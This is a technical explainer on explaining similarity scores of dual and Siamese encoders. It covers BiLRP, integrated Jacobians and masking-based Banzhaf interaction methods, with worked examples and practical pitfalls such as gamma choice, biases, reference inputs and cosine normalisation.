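1. Run both inputs through the encoder to get the embeddings.
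2. For each entry $m$, use LRP to pass $\phi_m(x)$ back to the features of $x$ and $\phi_m(x')$ back to the features of $x'$. This takes $2h$ backward passes.
3. For each $m$, multiply every value in one relevance map by every value in the other (the outer product, written $\otimes$), and add up the $h$ resulting tables:

$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(y,x,x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \mathrm{LRP}(\phi_m, x) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\phi_m, x')$$

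The result is the same as with the pair-by-pair rule. With 100 embedding entries, the first layer of VGG-16 needs about 210 million values instead of 1.1 trillion.

If the relevance maps for $x$ are the rows of a matrix $A$ and those for $x'$ are the rows of a matrix $B$, the pair matrix is $A^{\top}B$. Opitz and colleagues likewise describe BiLRP as a product of two matrices that resemble Jacobians, which contain an encoder's first derivatives. Eberle and colleagues note that other explanation techniques could fill the two matrices, but the result would lose its link to the Taylor expansion. The algebra also allows the two inputs to go through different networks, as long as LRP works on both networks.

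*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) applied BiLRP to sentence encoders with 768-dimensional embeddings. Each pair of sentences took 1,536 backward passes, or about two minutes on a GPU with 12 GB of memory. Running several passes at once reduces the time if there is enough memory.

The relevance maps of a sentence can be stored and reused for other pairs, which saves a lot of computation when comparing many inputs. For example, 100 sentences form 4,950 pairs. Computing each pair separately would take 7.6 million passes, but storing the maps reduces this to 76,800.

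### A worked example

Let the encoder be $\phi(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, where $W$ has the rows $(1,1)$ and $(2,-1)$. For $x = (1,1)$ the embedding is $(2,1)$, and for $x' = (2,1)$ it is $(3,3)$. The score is $2\times3 + 1\times3 = 9$.

Start with $\gamma = 0$. The first embedding entry adds the features, so its relevance maps are $(1,1)$ for $x$ and $(2,1)$ for $x'$. The second entry is twice the first feature minus the second, which gives $(2,-1)$ for $x$ and $(4,-1)$ for $x'$. The two outer products add up to

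$$R^{\gamma=0} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 8 & -2 \\ -4 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & -1 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the maps for the first embedding entry stay the same because doubling both of its weights doesn't change the shares. For the second entry, the weights become 4 and −1. The contributions from $x$ are now 4 and −1, which sum to 3, and the entry's value of 1 divides into $\tfrac43$ and $-\tfrac13$. The contributions from $x'$ are 8 and −1, which sum to 7, and the value of 3 divides into $\tfrac{24}{7}$ and $-\tfrac37$. The new pair matrix is

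$$R^{\gamma=1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 4.57 & -0.57 \\ -1.14 & 0.14 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6.57 & 0.43 \\ 0.86 & 1.14 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices sum to 9. Eberle and colleagues prove that BiLRP is conservative in this way at any $\gamma$ for ReLU networks without biases. They also prove that BiLRP with $\gamma = 0$ gives the same result as Hessian × Product, which would therefore have produced the matrix with 10 in the corner.

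Setting $\gamma = 1$ removes the negative cells but doesn't explain this encoder better. With $x'$ fixed, the score is $3(x_1+x_2) + 3(2x_1-x_2) = 9x_1$, so the second feature of $x$ has no effect on the score of 9. The matrix for $\gamma = 0$ shows this, since its second row, −2 and 2, sums to zero. The matrix for $\gamma = 1$ assigns 2 of the 9 points to that feature and doesn't show that a match and a clash cancel.

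A positive $\gamma$ is meant for networks whose derivatives jump. At $x = (1, 1.99)$, where the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ is almost off, $\gamma = 1$ gives the two features about 0.02 and −0.01, compared with 2 and −1.99 with $\gamma = 0$. With $\gamma = 1$, both values shrink smoothly to zero as the neuron switches off. Eberle and colleagues therefore describe BiLRP with $\gamma > 0$ as building a "robustified Hessian".

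### Choosing γ

Eberle and colleagues used larger values of $\gamma$ near the pixels than near the embedding. Their settings for VGG-16, with the embedding taken from layer 31, the last before the classifier, were:

| VGG-16 layers | Setting |
|---|---|
| 1 | A separate rule for pixels |
| 2–10 | $\gamma = 0.5$ |
| 11–17 | $\gamma = 0.25$ |
| 18–24 | $\gamma = 0.1$ |
| 25–31 | $\gamma = 0$ |

Setting $\gamma$ too low produces a noisy picture with many negative links. Setting it too high makes almost every link positive and spreads the links beyond the parts that match. Eberle and colleagues preferred intermediate values for photographs, and a small non-zero $\gamma$ also came closest to the correct answer in a test where that answer was known.

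For photographs, nobody knows the right links in advance. A user who keeps adjusting $\gamma$ until the explanation looks clean may be selecting the one they expected. Checking the sum of the pair matrix doesn't help, because every value of $\gamma$ passes that check. It is safer to fix the settings beforehand, compute the matrix again with a lower and a higher $\gamma$, and rely only on links that appear in all three matrices.

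Some studies avoid the choice by leaving the weights unmodified. *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (2023) applied BiLRP to historical documents with $\gamma = 0$ throughout. This setting makes BiLRP equivalent to Hessian × Product on a network of linear, ReLU and pooling layers.

The rule with $\gamma$ also assumes that activations are never negative, which is true after a ReLU but not after some other activation functions. A positive weight on a negative activation makes a negative contribution, which $\gamma$ then enlarges. Suppose two activations are both −1 and their weights are 1 and −3. The contributions are −1 and 3, and the neuron's output is 2. With $\gamma = 1$, the contributions become −2 and 3, which sum to 1. Dividing the output of 2 in proportion then gives −4 and 6, a more extreme attribution than the original −1 and 3. Zennit,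 a software package for LRP, includes a generalised version of the rule that accepts negative activations, with a default $\gamma$ of 0.25.

Pixels need their own rule for a related reason. The ordinary rule multiplies by the input value, so a pixel with the value zero can't receive relevance, even if the network depends on it heavily. The pixel rule instead measures each value from the lowest allowed value where the weight is positive and from the highest where it is negative. The user has to supply these limits. Most networks take normalised pixels, for which the usual limits of 0 and 1 are wrong, and values outside the stated range can get relevance with the wrong sign. Zennit accepts separate limits for each colour channel.

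### Shortening the embedding

BiLRP needs one pass per embedding dimension for each of the two images. At layer 31, VGG-16 turns an image of 128 by 128 pixels into 512 feature maps of 4 by 4, or 8,192 numbers, so each pair of images would need 16,384 passes. Eberle and colleagues added a layer that multiplies the embedding by a random matrix and outputs 100 numbers, which cuts the passes to 200. They found the resulting explanations detailed enough.

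A random projection preserves dot products only on average. If its entries are independent and Gaussian, projecting two unit-length embeddings with cosine $c$ to 100 dimensions gives a score with a standard error of $\sqrt{(1+c^2)/100}$, or about 0.11 when $c = 0.5$. BiLRP conserves the projected score, so the pair matrix can sum to 0.6 when the model's actual score is 0.5. The difference between the two scores is the projection error, and using four times as many dimensions halves its standard error.

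Random projection adds noise to the links. The original dot product multiplies each embedding entry only by its counterpart, but the projection adds a small random product between every pair of different entries. This can produce faint links between unrelated parts. These links change with the random matrix, so repeating the computation with a new matrix exposes them, and averaging over several matrices weakens them. For sentence embeddings of 768 numbers, the full computation is small enough to run without the projection.

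### Grouping pixels and drawing links

Two images of 128 by 128 pixels have 268 million pairs of pixels between them. Eberle and colleagues summed relevance over patches of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves 256 patches in each image and 65,536 cells in the pair matrix. The study of historical documents used patches of 15 by 15 pixels. For texts, it is natural to sum over the numbers in each token's vector.

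Summing each relevance map within each patch before taking the outer products gives the same result as summing afterwards and avoids building the huge pixel-by-pixel table. This works only for plain sums. Taking absolute values or discarding small values before the multiplication gives a different matrix, which no longer adds up to the score.

Patches that are too large merge a small object with its surroundings and can let positive and negative relevance cancel within a patch, while patches that are too small produce many weak, scattered links. Shifting the grid by half a patch helps test whether a link is real, because a real match should remain and a link that depended on the grid's position will fade or move.

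The usual display places the two inputs side by side and draws a line for each pair of patches. Eberle and colleagues used red lines for positive relevance and blue lines for negative relevance, with stronger relevance shown by more opaque lines. Kauffmann and colleagues left out lines for pairs with relevance close to zero, because tens of thousands of lines would cover the picture.

Leaving out weak links can mislead the reader when there are many of them. If the score is 1 and the picture shows 50 links worth 0.01 each, the visible links account for half the score, and the other half lies in more than 65,000 cells that the reader can't see. Printing the share of the score that the visible links account for fixes this. Always drawing the strongest link at full opacity can also mislead, because two unrelated photographs can then look as well matched as two copies of the same one.

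### Cosine scores

BiLRP explains a dot product, but many applications use the cosine. It is an easy mistake to treat the scaling to length one as another layer and take derivatives through it. With Hessian × Product, this gives a pair matrix in which every row and column sums to zero. The contributions of the features of $x$ have to cancel because multiplying $x$ by a positive number does not change the cosine. A total of zero for a pair with a high cosine is a clear sign of this mistake.

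The remedy is to compute the pair matrix for the dot product and divide it by the two lengths, treated as constants. Vasileiou and Eberle treat the denominators of normalisation layers inside transformers the same way. In the worked example, the lengths are $\sqrt5$ and $\sqrt{18}$, so the divisor is about 9.49 and the cells for $\gamma = 0$ sum to the cosine similarity, 0.95. The largest cell is 1.05, which is above the maximum possible cosine of 1, but the negative cells bring the sum down to 0.95.

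Holding the embedding lengths constant hides how a large object that appears in only one photograph can lower the cosine by lengthening that photograph's embedding. If the other embedding is zero in the entries for that object, the object gets no link in the pair matrix, which then contains the matches and clashes but not this reduction. Comparing the dot product and the two lengths before and after masking the object would reveal it.

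### Biases and batch normalisation

Most trained networks have biases, constants that each neuron adds to its weighted sum, so conservation no longer holds exactly. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 3 and −1 from its inputs and has a bias of 2, which makes its output 4. If the denominator includes the bias, the inputs receive 3 and −1, and the remaining 2 goes to the bias and is left out of the explanation. With a negative bias, the inputs receive more than the neuron's output. The formula in Julia-XAI's *API Reference*, the manual of an LRP package for the Julia language, includes the bias in the denominator.

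BiLRP loses relevance on both sides of the pair, and the retained fractions multiply. If the relevance maps for each input retain 80% of every embedding entry, the pair matrix accounts for only 64% of the score. Vasileiou and Eberle attribute the remaining gap in their own explanations to biases.

The alternative is to leave the bias out of the denominator, which Zennit allows with one setting. In the example, the inputs then receive 6 and −2, and the total is right again, but the inputs also get credit for a constant that doesn't depend on them. A small gap in the total is easier to interpret, because it indicates how much of the score the biases account for.

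Merging a batch-normalisation layer into the neighbouring linear layer can change the LRP explanation, even though it doesn't change the network's output. In a trained network, batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean from each value, divides by a stored standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts the result. The merge is possible because these steps amount to a multiplication and an addition. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* names batch normalisation as the most common way to encounter LRP's dependence on how a network is structured.

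For example, suppose one layer computes $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_2$, and the next computes $h_1 - h_2$, so the output is $x_1$. For the input $(1,1)$, a single layer with weights 1 and 0 gives all the credit to $x_1$ at any $\gamma$. LRP through the two layers with $\gamma = 1$ gives $\tfrac23$ to $x_1$ and $\tfrac13$ to $x_2$, even though $x_2$ has no effect on the output. The two versions agree when $\gamma = 0$, so computing the explanation once with $\gamma = 0$ can show whether the arrangement of the layers matters.

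Zennit handles this with tools called canonizers, which merge batch normalisation into the adjacent layer while the explanation runs. The merge can still go wrong. A GitHub bug report describes batch-normalisation layers in ResNet18, a common image network, that lost relevance even with the biases set to zero.

### Running BiLRP with existing software

Because BiLRP consists of ordinary LRP passes, any LRP package can do most of the computation. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021) introduced Zennit, a customisable PyTorch implementation of LRP and related methods. Kauffmann and colleagues used Zennit for their BiLRP analysis of image encoders based on ResNet50, a larger version of ResNet18.

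They report using Zennit's default LRP parameters, but Zennit has several built-in sets of rules, and the choice of set matters at least as much. EpsilonGammaBox is the closest to the settings of Eberle and colleagues. It uses $\gamma = 0.25$ in convolutional layers, an almost unmodified rule in dense layers, and the pixel rule at the input. EpsilonPlus passes only positive contributions through convolutional layers. In a plain stack of convolutions and ReLUs, this makes negative links impossible, so we can't infer from their absence whether the images clash.

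Each BiLRP backward pass has to start from the embedding entry itself, $\phi_m(x)$ or $\phi_m(x')$, which is easy to get wrong. The example in Zennit's *Getting started* passes back a 1 to select an output, which suits a heatmap because only the relative values matter there. If every BiLRP pass started from 1, all embedding entries would count equally, and the pair matrix of a network without biases would sum to $h$ rather than to the score. In the worked example, the total would be 2 instead of 9.

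Zennit also works only on networks built entirely from PyTorch modules, including the activation functions. Where no rule applies, it uses the ordinary gradient. The residual connections in ResNets add a layer's input to its output, and programmers often write them with a plus sign. The gradient of an addition passes the full relevance to both branches, so every such connection doubles the total for each input and quadruples the total of the pair matrix. Zennit's canonizer for ResNets replaces the plus sign with a module that can take a rule. Transformers need further rules for attention and layer normalisation.

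Most of these faults change the sum of a relevance map, so the quickest test is to compare each map's sum with $\phi_m(x)$ or $\phi_m(x')$. This gives $2h$ comparisons for each pair of inputs. Checking only the sum of the whole pair matrix is weaker, because an excess in one embedding entry can cancel a shortfall in another.

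## Computing pairwise attributions from gradients with integrated Jacobians

Integrated Jacobians extends integrated gradients to two inputs. It averages each encoder's derivatives along a path from a reference input to the actual input, then multiplies the two averages. Standard deep-learning software computes these derivatives automatically, and the method needs nothing else, so the same code can serve convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP's pair of encoders. BiLRP, by contrast, needs a propagation rule for every type of layer.

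### The four-term difference

Call the inputs $a$ and $b$ and their encoders $g$ and $h$, with embeddings of $K$ entries each. The score is $f(a,b) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(a)\,h_k(b)$. Each input also has a reference, $r_a$ or $r_b$. For CLIP, Moeller and colleagues use a black image and a sequence of padding tokens. They start from four scores:

$$\Delta = f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

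The second term is the caption's score against the black image, and the third is the image's score against the empty caption. Subtracting both removes the score of the two references twice, so the last term adds it back once. Multiplying out the dot products shows that $\Delta$ is itself a similarity score, between embeddings measured from their references:

$$\Delta = \langle\, g(a) - g(r_a),\; h(b) - h(r_b) \,\rangle$$

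A difference between two values of a function equals the integral of its derivative between them. Applying this once for each input turns $\Delta$ into a double integral:

$$\Delta = \sum_{i,j} \int_{r_b}^{b}\!\int_{r_a}^{a} \frac{\partial^2 f(x,y)}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j}\,dx_i\,dy_j$$

The mixed derivative measures how much a small increase in feature $i$ of one input changes the effect of feature $j$ of the other. In a dual encoder, $x$ appears only in $g$ and $y$ only in $h$, so this derivative is a sum of products, $\sum_k \frac{\partial g_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial h_k(y)}{\partial y_j}$. Each factor depends on only one integration variable, so the double integral splits into one integral per encoder.

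The path is a straight line, $x(\alpha) = r_a + \alpha(a - r_a)$. Averaging the encoder's Jacobian, its table of first derivatives, along this line gives the integrated Jacobian:

$$J^a_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_k(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial g_k(x(n/N))}{\partial x_i}$$

The same formula with $h$ gives $J^b$, and the pair matrix is

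$$A_{ij} = (a-r_a)_i\,(b-r_b)_j \sum_{k} J^a_{ki}\,J^b_{kj}$$

The cells add up to $\Delta$, apart from the error from the finite sum. They add up to the score only if the three terms that involve a reference are zero or cancel.

In a transformer, each token or image patch is a vector of several hundred numbers. Summing the attributions over those numbers leaves one cell per patch-token pair. Equivalently, each patch and each token receives a vector with $K$ entries, and each cell is the dot product of its patch's vector and its token's vector. The patch vectors add up to $g(a) - g(r_a)$. The method is the same for two images or two texts, except that one encoder processes both inputs.

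### A worked example

Let $g(a) = a^2$ and $h(b) = b$, with both references at 0 and inputs $a = 3$ and $b = 2$. The score $g(a)h(b) = a^2 b$ is 18. Its mixed derivative is $2a$, which equals 6 at the input, so Hessian × Product gives $3 \times 2 \times 6 = 36$. Hessian × Product is exact only for encoders whose output is proportional to their input, and it overestimates the score here because $a^2$ grows faster than that.

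As $a$ goes from 0 to 3, the slope of $a^2$ rises from 0 to 6 and averages 3. The slope of $h$ is 1 throughout. The integrated version therefore gives $3 \times 2 \times 3 \times 1 = 18$, the true score.

In practice, the average is taken over a finite number of points. Sampling at $n/N$ overestimates it here, giving 19.8 with 10 steps and 18.36 with 50, the number of steps Moeller and colleagues use for CLIP. Sampling at the midpoint of each step would give exactly 18 because the slope here increases linearly.

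Now let $g(a) = a^2 + 1$. The score becomes $10 \times 2 = 20$, but the attributions still sum to 18 because adding a constant doesn't change the derivative. The missing 2 is $f(r_a, b)$, the score between the reference and the second input. The reference is no longer uninformative because its embedding is now 1 instead of 0. Using more integration steps can't recover the missing 2.

The two errors can also partly offset each other. With 50 steps the matrix sums to 18.36, 1.64 below the score, and a more accurate integral widens that gap to 2. It is better to check the errors separately. Comparing the matrix's sum with $\Delta$ gives the integration error, and comparing $\Delta$ with the score gives the error from the references. The second comparison requires only the embeddings of the two references.

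### Finding a neutral reference

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) introduced the method for sentence encoders in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*. (Möller is spelled Moeller in the CLIP study.) They wanted the matrix to add up to the score exactly, which requires a reference whose embedding is zero. Such an input is hard to find, so they changed the model. For each text, they used an equally long sequence of padding tokens as the reference and subtracted its embedding from the text's embedding. They also replaced the cosine with the dot product, because a zero vector can't be scaled to length one.

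Shifting all the embeddings changes their similarities, so the model needs fine-tuning. Möller and colleagues trained it for five epochs on a standard collection of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. With cosine similarity, their best adjusted model reached a rank correlation of 85.9 (out of 100) with the ratings, 1.7 points below the same model fine-tuned in the usual way. With the dot product, which the matrix adds up to, it reached 82.6. Dividing the matrix by the two embedding lengths, as with BiLRP, would make it add up to the cosine instead.

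Accuracy fell further, from 86.1 to 77.7, for RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model with no earlier training as a sentence encoder. Whatever the accuracy, the explanation applies to the fine-tuned model, so someone who wants to know why an existing search engine ranked a document highly would be examining a different encoder from the one that produced the ranking.

In 2024 the same three researchers addressed this in *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*. They trained adjusted models that use the cosine and predict about as well as standard ones. They also applied the formula to unmodified models, which gives approximate attributions. These often agreed with the exact ones at deeper layers, but they are not guaranteed to sum to the score. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* overstates this result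 by calling the agreement very good and concluding that the reference scores can be ignored in practice.

For a Siamese encoder, at least one of the terms involving the reference can be large. If both texts have the same reference, $f(r,r)$ is the squared length of the reference's embedding when the score is a dot product, and 1 when it is a cosine. For example, if two sentences have a cosine of 0.8 with each other and each has a cosine of 0.2 with the reference, then $\Delta = 0.8 - 0.2 - 0.2 + 1 = 1.4$.

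The 2025 version for CLIP allows two different encoders and leaves the model unchanged. It assumes that all three reference terms are close to zero, but whether this holds depends on the model and the inputs. For example, a black image is not a neutral reference for a caption about a night sky. Suppose an image and its caption score 0.30 and each of the three reference terms is 0.15. Then $\Delta$ is 0.15, and the matrix accounts for half the score. The matrix still explains exactly how much the two inputs match beyond their match with the references. That may be the more useful quantity, but readers should know whether they are seeing a breakdown of it or of the full score.

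The reference affects individual cells as well as the total. In pixel-level attribution with a black reference, the factor $(a - r_a)_i$ is zero for black pixels, so a black object receives no attribution. The sign of a cell also depends on the reference, so a negative value does not necessarily mean that the model treats a word and a region as a mismatch.

The gaze study treats negative attributions as unreliable and sets them to zero. It also excludes one CLIP checkpoint that gave negative attributions to an object the captions were about to name, and it explains this as a problem with the model or the software. Comparing $\Delta$ with the score would be an easy first check in such cases.

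### Stopping at an intermediate layer

The path can start at any layer. One can run a black image and a photograph through the first layers of the encoder and mix the resulting hidden vectors instead of the images. The endpoints lead to the same embeddings as before, so the cells still sum to $\Delta$. Moeller and colleagues do this at the second-last hidden layer of each CLIP encoder. In PyTorch, this requires one hook, a function that intercepts a layer's values, and no change to the model's code.

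The main reason is cost. The fewer layers lie between the path and the embedding, the less the derivatives vary along it and the fewer steps the sum needs. Möller and colleagues measured this on a 12-layer sentence encoder:

| Layer | Steps | Mean error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50 | 0.005 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 0.002 |
| Shallower layers | 2,500 | Not yet converging |

The number of steps needed varies between models. In an equally deep encoder based on RoBERTa, attributions to the input had an error of about 0.01 at 2,500 steps. Moeller and colleagues call the number of steps the method's only hyperparameter and say that raising it can only help. That is true in the limit, but approaching the limit can take many steps, as it does for the first encoder's shallow layers. The user also has to choose the layer and the reference.

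Attributing to a hidden layer weakens the link between a position and the word or patch that started there. Suppose two tokens have values $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the first layer replaces the second value with $x_1 + x_2$, and the rest of the encoder outputs that value. The output is 2. Attributing it to the input gives each token 1, while attributing it to the hidden layer gives the second position the full 2, even though half of that came from the first token.

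Similarly, the vector at "good" in "not good" may already contain the negation by the ninth layer, in which case a strong link from "good" to "bad" in the other sentence would be a link from "not good". In CLIP's text encoder, each token can draw only on the words before it, so in "a dog playing with a frisbee" the vector at "frisbee" can carry information about the dog, but not the reverse. Deleting the earlier word and recomputing the matrix shows whether a link depends on that word.

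Computing attributions at too deep a layer loses a different kind of information. After the last layer, Möller and colleagues' encoder only averages the token vectors, so the attribution matrix reduces to dot products between them. About 95% of these attributions were positive, whereas 38% were negative one layer earlier. In one of their sentence pairs, the word "poorly" lowered the score at layers 7 and 11 but had no such effect at the output. A claim that an encoder ignores a word therefore needs to specify the layer. Checking the sum of the attributions doesn't help in choosing a layer, because the total is the same at every layer.

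### Interaction-CAM as a special case

Interaction-CAM, which Fawaz Sammani and colleagues published in 2023, extends Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method for image classifiers, to pairs of inputs. It takes the derivatives once, at the real inputs, and multiplies them by the hidden activations:

$$A_{ij} = a_i\,b_j \sum_k \frac{\partial g_k(a)}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{\partial h_k(b)}{\partial b_j}$$

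Here $a$ and $b$ are the activations at the chosen layers. Moeller and colleagues show that integrated Jacobians reduce to this formula when $N = 1$ and both references are zero. The single sample is then the real input, at the end of the path. The formula is the same as Hessian × Product, but applied to a hidden layer instead of the pixels, so it gives 36 in the worked example.

They call $N = 1$ the worst possible approximation of the integral. However, it is exact if the layers above the chosen one are positively homogeneous, because the derivatives are then constant from zero to the input. CLIP's transformer layers are not positively homogeneous. Interaction-CAM did worse than the 50-step version in Moeller and colleagues' tests on CLIP, but the two differ in their references as well as in $N$, so the tests don't isolate the benefit of integrating.

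### Comparison with BiLRP

| | Integrated Jacobians | BiLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Differentiable encoders | A propagation rule for every type of layer |
| Backward passes for two texts with 768-entry embeddings | 76,800 with 50 steps | 1,536 |
| Main choices | References, layer, number of steps | Rules and $\gamma$ for each layer |
| Sum of the pair matrix | $\Delta$, up to integration error | The score, for ReLU networks without biases |

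Integrated Jacobians needs as many passes at each point on the path as BiLRP needs in total. Batching the passes and reusing stored results help, as they do with BiLRP, and stopping at a late layer shortens each pass. For short texts, forward-mode differentiation can save more because it needs one pass per token at each point instead of one per embedding entry.

In the gaze study, a complete run took 2 to 10 minutes on GPUs with 48 GB of memory, depending on the size of the CLIP model. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) report in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* that computing integrated Jacobians on CLIP takes much longer than running their own method.

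BiLRP doesn't require a reference input, which removes one source of error. But it loses relevance to biases in a way that is hard to predict, whereas integrated Jacobians subtracts constants out and leaves a gap that can be computed from three extra scores. Integrated Jacobians is therefore easier to get right for a sentence transformer or a CLIP model with layer normalisation and smooth activations. BiLRP is more attractive when the explanation has to reach the input tokens or pixels, because propagating relevance further back adds no passes.

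On a positively homogeneous network with references at zero, integrated Jacobians, Hessian × Product and BiLRP with $\gamma = 0$ all give the same matrix. BiLRP's matrix can differ only when $\gamma$ is positive. Integration also doesn't remove sudden jumps in the derivatives in this setting, because each neuron is either on or off along the whole line from zero to the input.

LRP can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Integrated Jacobians avoid this problem at the input, but not when the path starts at a hidden layer, because the two networks can have different hidden layers.

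### Why cross-encoders fall outside the derivation

The four-term difference and the double integral hold for any smooth model with two inputs, but the next step requires the score to be a sum of products of separate embeddings. A cross-encoder's score doesn't have this form, so its mixed derivative at a point depends on both inputs at once. One would have to compute true second derivatives at every combination of positions on the two paths, or 2,500 points instead of 50 on each path.

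Those derivatives can also miss the interaction. Baniecki and colleagues point out that second derivatives with respect to the input vanish in standard ReLU networks. For example, the small cross-encoder $f(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, with references at 0 and both inputs at 1, gives a score of 1. All three reference terms are 0, so $\Delta = 1$ and the whole score comes from the interaction. But the mixed derivative is zero wherever it exists, so a sum over sample points would return 0.

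A dual encoder with ReLUs avoids this problem because its mixed derivative is a product of first derivatives. For the cross-encoder, evaluating the four scores directly gives the right answer without derivatives.

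## Computing interactions by masking parts of the inputs

Computing the four scores directly works for any model that returns a similarity score, including a cross-encoder or a commercial model that doesn't expose its gradients. The user only needs a way to hide parts of an input, such as blanking a patch or blocking a word. Masking methods hide many subsets of parts, record the score for each, and fit a simple formula to the results.

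### One patch and one word

Suppose the image has one patch and the caption has one word. There are four ways to mask this pair:

| Visible parts | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| Patch only | 0.10 |
| Word only | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.30 |

Let $\nu(M)$ be the score when only the parts in the set $M$ are visible. The formula to fit has a constant, an effect for each part and an effect for each pair:

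$$\hat\nu(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

The constant is 0.05, the score with everything hidden. Revealing the patch alone adds 0.05, and revealing the word alone adds 0.07. These three numbers sum to 0.17, but the score with both visible is 0.30, so the interaction is the remaining 0.13. This interaction equals the four-term difference in integrated Jacobians if the masked inputs serve as the references.

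The fitted effects also give a heatmap. Under the conversion rule that Baniecki and colleagues proved, the value of part $i$ is

$$R_i = e_i + p \sum_{j \neq i} e_{ij}$$

where $p$ is the probability that each of the other parts is visible. At $p = 0.5$, the patch gets $0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.13 = 0.115$ and the word gets $0.07 + 0.5 \times 0.13 = 0.135$. The patch's value is an average, since revealing the patch adds 0.05 when the word is hidden and 0.18 when it is visible.

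The two values sum to 0.25, which is the full score minus the score with everything hidden. At $p = 0.7$ they would be 0.141 and 0.161, which sum to 0.302. A heatmap made with a $p$ other than 0.5 therefore doesn't generally satisfy conservation, even when the formula fits perfectly.

### Fitting many parts at once

With 196 patches and 30 tokens, there are about $10^{68}$ possible masks, and the formula has 25,652 coefficients. No formula of this kind can match every score exactly, because the effect of a pair may depend on which other parts are visible. FIxLIP (Baniecki et al., NeurIPS 2025) draws random masks in which each part is visible with probability $p$, then chooses the coefficients that minimise the average squared error, $(\nu(M) - \hat\nu(M))^2$.

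The resulting pair effects are weighted Banzhaf interaction indices, which come from the study of voting power. The index for parts $i$ and $j$ is the average of the four-term difference over random sets $S$ of the other parts:

$$e_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_S\left[\nu(S \cup \{i,j\}) - \nu(S \cup \{i\}) - \nu(S \cup \{j\}) + \nu(S)\right]$$

*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010), by Jean-Luc Marichal and Pierre Mathonet, introduced the index through this kind of least-squares fit. They caution that no single interaction index suits every practical situation. The better-known Shapley interaction index averages the same difference but gives every size of $S$ the same total weight. It equals the average of the Banzhaf index, weighted evenly over all $p$ from 0 to 1.

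Suppose that two patches show the same dog. The word "dog" has an interaction of 0.13 with the first patch when the second is hidden, but only 0.03 when the second is visible, because the first patch then adds little. The Banzhaf index for the word and the first patch is $0.13(1-p) + 0.03p$, which is 0.10 at $p = 0.3$ and 0.06 at $p = 0.7$. Both values are correct, but the lower $p$ measures the patch's contribution with more of the other evidence hidden.

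### Why heavily masked inputs are a problem

An encoder trained on ordinary photographs and captions can behave unpredictably when most of an image is blank or a caption is missing most of its words. Its scores for such inputs may be poor evidence of how it handled the original pair. Baniecki and colleagues therefore favour raising $p$ above 0.5, which gives more weight to lightly masked inputs. In their deletion tests, $p = 0.7$ worked better when up to half of the input was missing, and $p = 0.3$ worked better when more was missing.

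Even so, the sampled inputs are far from intact. With 226 parts, almost every mask leaves between 90 and 136 visible at $p = 0.5$, and about 137 to 179 at $p = 0.7$. The samples used for the fit almost never include the original pair, so the coefficients need not add up to its score. Comparing their sum with that score takes no extra work and shows how far the explanation is extrapolating.

Raising $p$ further makes the interaction estimate noisier for the same number of masks, because it requires masks that hide both parts. Such masks make up 25% of the total at $p = 0.5$, 9% at $p = 0.7$ and only 1% at $p = 0.9$.

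How a part is hidden also matters, for the same reason that the reference input matters in integrated Jacobians. FIxLIP sets hidden patches to zero after the image is normalised, which makes them a uniform average colour. For text, it hides tokens with the encoder's attention mask and always keeps the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of the caption. Deleting words or replacing them with a filler token would give the encoder a different input and could change the interactions.

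### Getting m² scores from m masks

Because a dual encoder encodes the image and text separately, FIxLIP can draw $m$ masks for each, encode each masked input once, and compute the similarity of every masked image with every masked text. With $m = 1{,}000$, this gives a million scores from 2,000 encodings.

The trick requires the image masks to be independent of the text masks. The weighted Banzhaf index meets this requirement because each part is hidden independently of the others. The Shapley weights depend on the total number of visible parts across both inputs, and Baniecki and colleagues say it is unknown whether those weights can be split into separate distributions for images and texts.

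The numbers of image and text masks can differ. FIxLIP's default rule uses more masks for the input with more parts. For 49 patches, 10 tokens and a budget of about 2.1 million scores, it uses 7,096 masked images and 296 masked texts.

A million scores obtained this way are less informative than a million independent ones, because each masked image appears in 1,000 of them. Baniecki and colleagues bound the variance of the estimated fitting error. With 1,000 masks per input, the estimate is at best as precise as one from a million independent scores and at worst about as precise as one from 500. Where it falls between these limits depends on the model and the inputs.

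The method made model inference more than 20 times faster on SigLIP-2, a Google model that also compares images with texts. Computing the whole explanation was only about 5 times faster, because it also involves drawing the masks and solving the regression, which Baniecki and colleagues had not optimised.

*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) uses a slower method. For each sampled mask, it computes the four-term difference for every pair of a hidden patch and a hidden word. With 49 patches and 10 words, a typical mask needs about 370 model runs, although a dual encoder could compute all of those scores from about 30 encodings. On a laptop with an Apple M2 Max chip, one image-text pair took 17.5 seconds with 32 masks and 70 seconds with 128.

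The method's advantage is its generality, and Wang and Wang also apply it to question-answering models that process the image and text together. They define their interactions by the Shapley index, but their printed algorithm draws all masks with equal probability and takes a plain average, which estimates the Banzhaf index at $p = 0.5$. They also describe spreading the samples over mask sizes, but the printed algorithm omits this step.

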